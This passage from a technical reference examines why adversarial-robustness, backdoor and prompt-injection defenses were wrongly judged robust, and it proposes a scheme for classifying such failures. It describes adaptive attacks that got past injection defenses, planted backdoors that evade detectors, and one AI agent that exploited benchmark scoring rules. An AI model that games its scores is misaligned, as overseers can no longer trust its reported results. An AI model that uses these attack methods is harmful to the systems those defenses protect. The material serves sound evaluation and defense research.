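Defenses that clean images with a diffusion model may be another example. *Auto-ART* attributes the inflated results of earlier evaluations to too few random draws as well as incorrect gradients. If researchers had corrected the gradients first and seen accuracy collapse, they would have had little reason to check the number of draws.

Hindsight can also mislead, because warning signs look obvious once somebody has found the error. In his blog post on Sabre, Carlini wrote that the paper's figures contained all the evidence needed to see that the evaluation was wrong. This is fair for the accuracy at ε = 0.5, which was impossible whether or not anyone had found a bug. But he also criticized the paper for omitting gradient-free attacks, and a sound evaluation might omit them too. To measure how useful such a sign is, researchers could give reviewers a mix of sound and flawed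 evaluations, without saying which is which, and count the false alarms as well as the errors they catch.

### Controls for an explanation

A successful attack within the threat model proves that a defense has adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why an earlier attack missed them. Carlini broke Sabre's fourth release by reversing the direction of every attack step, which reduced accuracy to 4%. He suggested, without testing either explanation, that retraining might have made the gradients point backward or that the part of the defense that rebuilds images might have changed.

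Showing that an explanation is right takes more runs than showing that an attack works. Suppose a team attacks a randomized image defense. The old attack leaves 70% accuracy, and a new one that averages the gradient over ten random draws leaves 10%. The team concludes that randomness had hidden the gradient. Three controls would help test this:

| Robust accuracy (invented) | Old attack | New attack |
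|---|---|---|
| Defended model | 70% | 10% |
| The same model without the defense | 5% | 5% |
| Adversarially trained model, known to keep about 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Defended model, with extra restarts instead of averaging | 70% | 66% |

Comparing the defended model with the undefended one shows how much the defense contributes. Here it contributed at most five points, so it was almost useless, whatever the reason for the old result.

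Running the new attack on the adversarially trained model tests whether the attack stays within its perturbation limit. If that model's accuracy had fallen to 5%, the team should have suspected a bug before announcing a breakthrough. This control would probably have exposed the error in the first re-evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere*. For example, an attack whose limit grew by 8/255 per stage could have reduced the accuracy of the model trained with pixel reweighting from about 44% to 11% after two stages and to less than 1% after four.

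The last row is a sham change, which has the side effects of the real change but omits the part that is supposed to matter. Averaging over ten draws takes ten times as much computation, so the team spends the same computation on restarting the old attack. Accuracy stays high, which supports the explanation. If it had fallen to 15%, the extra computation would have been enough to explain most of the drop. When a correction requires retraining the defense, a suitable sham is to retrain it without the correction, because a new random seed alone may change the result.

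### Who should check a post-mortem?

A defense's developers know its code and have a strong reason to look for mistakes in an attack on it. Fort found an error that the group had missed. But developers have less reason to look for mistakes that favor their defense, and they don't always cooperate. Carlini offered Sabre's developers his adversarial examples for the fourth release, but they were unwilling to test them despite several requests.

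Independent researchers can check for errors in both directions, including by showing that a defense holds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tests Progent, which restricts what an AI agent may do. Progent's developers had already tested it against adaptive attacks, which the developers of many similar defenses had not done. The paper repeats and extends their test on a different, open-weight model. Over three runs, attack success stayed low, at 2.6% under the adaptive attack. Such confirmations are valuable because researchers who look only for defenses to break will rarely publish them.

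AI systems could make this kind of checking take much less work. In 2024, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 testing guidelines and images from the Sabre paper, and asked it to name one sign that the evaluation might be flawed. It identified the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the rise in accuracy under attack. But he had told it which paragraph or figure to focus on, and had worded the question as if there were a flaw to find. Sabre's developers objected that a model's answers depend on its inputs. They were wrong about the two flaws, which were real, but right that he had not tested unaided review. Asking the same question about sound papers would have shown how often GPT-4 raised false alarms.

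Breaking defenses is easier to score automatically. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an AI agent a defense's code and counts the defense as broken if the agent's images reduce accuracy to less than half its normal level. The first version of the paper, by Carlini and colleagues, also recorded how far each agent got. The best one, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached these stages on the 51 real-world implementations:

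| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Ran the defense in a usable form | 31 |
| Computed a gradient through it | 22 |
| Carried out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carried out PGD | 11 |

Between the second and third stages, the agent failed only when it had a gradient that was useless for finding adversarial examples. In one case, the gradient it had written just added up the image's pixels. When PGD failed because the defense obscured the gradient, the agent never found the right fix.

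Later agents did better. In the conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that an ensemble broke 87% of the defenses that had been rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of the real-world ones. Because the agents have difficulty with messy research code, a failed AI attack is weak evidence that a defense is robust. In the paper's first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old release of a software library, and the agents spent most of their time calling functions that didn't exist in that release.

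Newer systems adapt their attacks to language model defenses. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to test ten prompt injection defenses. Five had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the adaptive attack got past all of those five except Progent. This result agrees with the independent replication, which makes it less likely that either came from a weak attack or a bug.

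In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by combining known ideas. But one agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring rules. Its apparent gains disappeared on targets it hadn't seen. Researchers therefore need to score an AI investigator's successes separately, just as they would a person's.

None of these tests measures whether an AI agent can explain a failure. An agent gets the same score on *AutoAdvExBench* whether it understands a defense's weakness or finds a working attack by trial and error. To test explanations, researchers could plant a known error in a sound evaluation, then ask the agent to identify the error and predict the effect of correcting it alone. The test should also include evaluations with no planted error, so that an agent can't do well by always reporting a flaw.

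## What would a sound classification of failures need?

A post-mortem explains one failure, but finding out whether coding errors ruin more defenses than false assumptions do requires sorting many failures by cause. Different people should sort the same failure the same way. Security researchers and software engineers have published several related schemes, but most of them sort something other than causes.

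### Schemes that classify attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the closest thing to an official scheme. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its development or use, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps developers write a threat model, but the scheme doesn't distinguish one broken defense from another because it has no category for what went wrong in a particular test. Attacks on Sabre, defensive distillation and the error-correcting-codes defense would all come under "evasion", as would altering an image to fool an undefended classifier. Vassilev and colleagues discuss evaluation only as a general difficulty, noting that new defenses often look powerful because thorough testing is hard and slow.

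Microsoft's older list, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), also names failures after attacks. It has 11 intentional failures, such as poisoning and model stealing, and six unintended ones. The unintended ones include "Common Corruption", when a system can't handle tilted or noisy images, and "Incomplete Testing", when nobody tested it in realistic conditions. Common corruption is a symptom, while incomplete testing is a reason developers might not notice it. If developers test a camera system only on upright pictures and it fails on tilted ones, the failure belongs under both headings. The list was still useful for its purpose of giving engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary.

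*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating Microsoft's failure modes as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of types of software flaw. A catalog of weaknesses would need to describe what in the system lets an attack work, but one of those failure modes, "perturbation attack", describes what an attacker does.

Newer schemes have similar limits. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories to a 2025 list for AI agents, after a year of testing by the company's red team. Many of the original categories were attacks, such as impersonation and memory poisoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) pays more attention to evaluation, listing the main limitation of each kind of jailbreak defense and what an evaluation should include. This is useful for planning a test, but less so for explaining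 why an earlier one went wrong.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) lists technical causes separately. But it covers harm from AI systems in real use, whereas most of the defenses in the earlier sections failed in a laboratory.

### Schemes that classify research mistakes

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) classifies mistakes in research into ten pitfalls, arranged by stage of work from data collection to deployment. Each of the 30 papers it covers from leading security conferences had at least three.

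One of their own experiments shows why counting pitfalls doesn't explain a result. They trained the malware detector Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play too, the share of malware that Drebin caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. The address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

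This experiment involves three of the ten pitfalls. The two kinds of app came from different stores (sampling bias), the model could use the store as a shortcut (spurious correlation), and an unsuitable performance measure made the damage hard to see. These problems form a single chain, but counting pitfalls would record them as three separate faults. A pitfall can also be present without changing the result much, which is why Arp and colleagues ran experiments as well as reading papers.

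Veldanda and Garg list only three pitfalls in backdoor defenses, but they still mix flaws in a defense with gaps in its evaluation. The pitfalls are trying too few of the attacker's possible training settings, making restrictive assumptions about the backdoor, and never attacking those assumptions. The detector ABS, for example, assumes that a single neuron can switch a backdoor on. Veldanda and Garg planted a backdoor that needs both a yellow triangle and a red square, and ABS missed it because of that assumption. The developers of ABS didn't discover the problem themselves because they hadn't tested it against an attack designed to violate the assumption.

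Pintor and colleagues' indicators avoid this confusion by linking each fault to a measurement and a fix, but they cover only gradient-based attacks.

### Labels taken from the repair

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) had programmers at IBM assign each defect to one of eight types, based on what they changed to fix it. A defect fixed in a few lines, such as by setting a correct starting value, was an "assignment" error, and one that needed a formal change to the design was a "function" error. Chillarege and colleagues argued that programmers know what they have just repaired, whereas asking them where the defect entered the project only collects opinions.

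They recorded separately what had exposed each defect, which they called its trigger. In an IBM operating system, they found that boundary conditions, such as values at the edge of an allowed range, were the main trigger for errors that corrupted the computer's memory. Timing had triggered only 12.4% of these errors. Engineers had commonly believed that timing was the usual trigger, which would have made testing on many kinds of hardware the obvious remedy. The finding meant that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find more errors for the same effort.

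Both ideas are useful for broken defenses, but the method needs changes. Programmers normally repair a software defect so that the program works. Researchers who break a defense have usually repaired the attack used to evaluate it and left the defense broken, so the repair identifies the fault in the evaluation but not the one in the defense. IBM's scheme also gives every defect exactly one type, but many failed evaluations had several faults.

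### A proposed scheme

The following scheme is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a large set of failures. It starts by recording separately what failed:

| What failed | When the label applies |
|---|---|
| Design | The method doesn't stop the attack even when the code is correct |
| Code | A program does something its developers didn't intend; the record names the program, such as the defense or the attack |
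| Evaluation | The tests could not have revealed the weakness even if all the code had been correct |
| Threat model | Realistic attackers know more or can do more than the developers assumed |
| Claim | The developers claim more than their tests cover |

DEEPSEC shows why a classification needs separate entries for a defense's design and its code. If the only entry were "adversarial training failed", readers would attribute errors in DEEPSEC's implementation to the method.

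A failure can have several causes, so the scheme also records each one's role. A cause is sufficient if it would have produced the misleading result alone. It is contributing if it produced part of the result, or mattered only in combination with another cause. A fault that made no difference is recorded as merely present. With SecAlign, for example, an investigator who stopped after finding the mismatched prompt template would have missed the weak search, which mattered far more.

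To assign these labels, investigators start with the corrected evaluation and put one fault back at a time. In the invented example of the rounding defense, accuracy under the corrected attack is 5%. Putting the useless gradient back raises it to the published 80%, so that fault is sufficient. Putting the short attack back raises it only to 9%, so that fault is a contributing cause.

Correcting one fault at a time in the original evaluation can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attack has two bugs, either of which would stop it from working. Correcting either one alone changes nothing because the other remains, so an investigator could dismiss both as harmless.

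Every label should come with a test that could have proved it wrong. Zhu and colleagues searched for altered triggers that worked on repaired models. They also ran the search on clean models, where it often worked too, so its success on repaired models did not prove that backdoors had survived repair.

A similar approach works for AI agents, where a second run can turn out differently by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 536 failed runs by teams of agents, then replayed each run up to a suspicious step, changed that step and let the agents continue. One such repair fixed 20.15% of the failures, while starting over fixed at most 6.90%, even with three attempts. This supports the diagnosis in the runs that were fixed. The other 80% remain unexplained, because the diagnosis may have been wrong or the repair poor. Replays with no repair reproduced the original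 failure only about 81% of the time, so a single success could be luck.

The scheme therefore grades the evidence for each cause. Evidence is strong if somebody changed only the suspected factor and the result ruled out the main rival explanation. It is partial if the result changed as predicted but other things changed too, or if chance could account for much of the difference. It is weak if it rests only on plots, reading the code or general arguments. For example, the evidence that a false assumption caused BEAT to miss the EmbedX backdoor is only partial, because the researchers had also switched to smaller models without safety training. Without a grade, the false assumption would look like an established cause.

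Each record also needs the exact version of the defense and the threat model. TAR's developers later narrowed their claim, so a record marked only "TAR: broken" would not show which claim had failed. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) points out that one product name can cover several versions of a commercial language model, and shows that the version affects how well the model resists jailbreaks.

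Finally, the classification has to allow "undetermined" as an answer. Carlini had only untested explanations for why his attack on Sabre's fourth release worked, and if he had been required to give a cause, one of these guesses would have been recorded as data. For the same reason, Arp et al. and Evertz et al. both allow "unclear from text". Evertz et al. also use "likely present", for example when a test set was already online before a model's developer finished collecting training data. An "undetermined" label is most useful when it comes with a description of the experiment that would settle the question.

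### Eight cases

The table applies the scheme to eight cases from earlier sections. It lists only the best-supported cause or causes of each.

| Case | What failed | Role | Test that could have refuted this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabre, first release, MNIST | Code of the attack: an unnecessary wrapper | Contributing, perhaps sufficient | Remove the wrapper and see whether accuracy stays high | Strong |
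| Pang and colleagues' diverse models | Evaluation: only ten attack steps | Sufficient | Run 100 steps and see whether accuracy stays at 48% | Strong |
| Error-correcting codes | Code of the defense: rounding errors | Undetermined | Repeat the MNIST test with only the arithmetic corrected | Partial |
| *Ensemble everything everywhere*, demonstration model | Evaluation: CrossMax and randomness misled the attack | Contributing | Attack a version without CrossMax and try the images on the full defense | Partial |
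| SPECTRE, against Qi and colleagues' attacks | Design: assumed latent separability | Contributing | Add correctly labeled trigger images in stages and see whether detection holds | Strong |
| TAR, claim of 5,000 steps | Claim, and code of the tests: overridden random seeds | Contributing | Correct the seeds and see whether results stay stable | Partial |
| MELON, Llama model | Threat model: attacker doesn't know about the defense | Contributing | Inform the attacker and see whether attack success stays at 76% | Partial |
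| ECSO, disguised requests | Code of the test: the defense received the original request | Sufficient | Supply the disguised request and see whether the benefit remains | Strong |

Even in Sabre, one of the clearest cases, the wrapper's role is not fully established. Removing the wrapper reduced accuracy to below 5%, so the short attack could not have produced the published result by itself. Showing that the wrapper alone could have produced it would require running the longer attack with the wrapper still in place.

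The ECSO case fits badly because its evaluation gave the defense information that it would not have in real use, whereas the other faulty evaluations in the table made the attack too weak. Zhang and colleagues point out that a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem. With the same attack, prompts and judge, ECSO had a statistically significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text its internal checks received.

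This case could also go under "evaluation", because the test was unrealistic, or under "threat model", because a threat model should specify what the defense can see as well as what the attacker can do. The table lists it under "code" because the correction changed which text the program passed on, and IBM's rule is to label a fault by its repair. That choice is partly a convention. If many similar cases appear, "information given to the defense" may deserve its own category.

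### Objections to the scheme

One objection is that the categories overlap. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much this can distort a classification. Twelve language models answered math problems in eleven languages, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, also looked for the reasons behind all 1,546 wrong answers. About half of these answers showed evidence of more than one kind of failure. The program gave each answer a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match.

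"Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices an important detail and then drops or misuses it, came first in that order and was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty checked "Reasoning Drift" first instead, that became the most common failure in eleven of them. Across all possible orders, Collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The proposed scheme avoids this dependence on order by allowing several labels for each case. The shares then no longer add up to 100%, so anyone who publishes them should also report how often the labels occur together.

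Another objection is that "wrong assumption" is too broad to explain any particular failure, since every broken defense assumed that the attack which broke it would fail. Other broad causes have the same weakness. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) argues that several defenses damaged AI agents because the extra training taught the agents superficial shortcuts. The paper rules out malicious text as the cause of some failures, because those agents failed at their first step, before they had received any outside text. But it also treats similar failures in different defenses as a sign of shortcut learning, and any other damage from the extra training could produce the same similarity.

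The label is useful only if researchers can measure the assumption separately from the attack's success. Qi and colleagues, for example, measured latent separability directly with silhouette scores. Such a measurement can also help rule the label out, as it did when Activation Clustering missed the ISSBA attack.

Published breaks are a biased sample, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques and tested them on different benchmarks. They warn that the results may not be comparable across defenses. Researchers also tend to find the causes they have tools for. They have automatic checks for a missing gradient but none for an exaggerated claim, so a tally of known causes would probably overstate how common gradient problems are.

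Researchers could reduce this bias by taking every defense from chosen conferences and years, as Abad and colleagues did in their review of backdoor defenses, and attacking all of them with similar effort. Some defenses would still survive only because the attacks were too weak. Until somebody does such a study, a classification can show which causes occur and how to recognize them, but not how common each one is.

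### Would two people classify alike?

To check whether the scheme is usable, two people should label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree is too generous a measure, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each choose one main label for 100 broken defenses:

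| Invented example | Second person: evaluation | Second person: design | Second person: undetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: evaluation | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| First person: design | 7 | 15 | 3 | 25 |
| First person: undetermined | 8 | 2 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 15 + 15 = 75 cases. The first person chose "evaluation" half the time and the second 60% of the time, so by chance both would choose it in 30% of cases. The other two labels add 5% each, which makes the expected agreement 40%:

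κ = (0.75 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.58

Since the proposed scheme allows several labels per case, researchers would calculate kappa separately for each label, treating it as a yes-or-no question. They should also publish the counts, because kappa can be low for a rare label even when people agree on most cases. If two people each mark "threat model" in five of 100 cases, and two of those cases are the same, they agree on 94% of all cases, but kappa is only about 0.37.

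The number of cases matters too. An approximate standard error for kappa is

√( pₒ(1 − pₑ′) / n ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ′ = pₒ

which is the same as √( pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n ) / (1 − pₑ), where n is the number of cases. With 100 cases, a kappa of 0.58 has a 95% range of about 0.44 to 0.72. With 30 cases, the range is 0.33 to 0.84. The eight cases in the earlier table are far too few, since a single changed answer would move kappa by about 0.2.

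Published results suggest that agreeing on causes is difficult. Beesetty's model and native speakers of the eleven languages agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly better than chance on whether the failure was Compositional Collapse (0.093). Two native speakers agreed with each other much better on that category (0.659), so it was usable. When Beesetty gave the model the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so most of the disagreement had come from the wording of the instructions.

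Unclear boundaries between categories also lower agreement between reviewers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which classifies failures of AI agents, attributes much of its low initial kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 to them. Arp and colleagues reached 0.832 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, before settling disputes. But their reviewers met regularly and revised the criteria twice, each time re-reviewing the papers they had already finished, so people with only the written criteria might agree less.

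A fair test of the proposed scheme would therefore use written definitions, practice cases that don't count toward the result, and people who had no part in designing it. These people should work from the original paper, the code, the attack and any reply from the developers. If they read only the post-mortem, they may agree simply because they accepted its explanation. For example, two people who had read only DEEPSEC's results could agree perfectly that adversarial training was the weaker method.

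Disagreements that lean in one direction are worth tracing to individual cases. Beesetty's inspecting model used the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did, but only 1.17 times as often outside one group of two problems. The Bengali and Chinese translations in that group had lost an essential clause, so the reference answers no longer matched the problems the models were solving, and the inspecting model wrongly attributed the mismatch to the models' reasoning.
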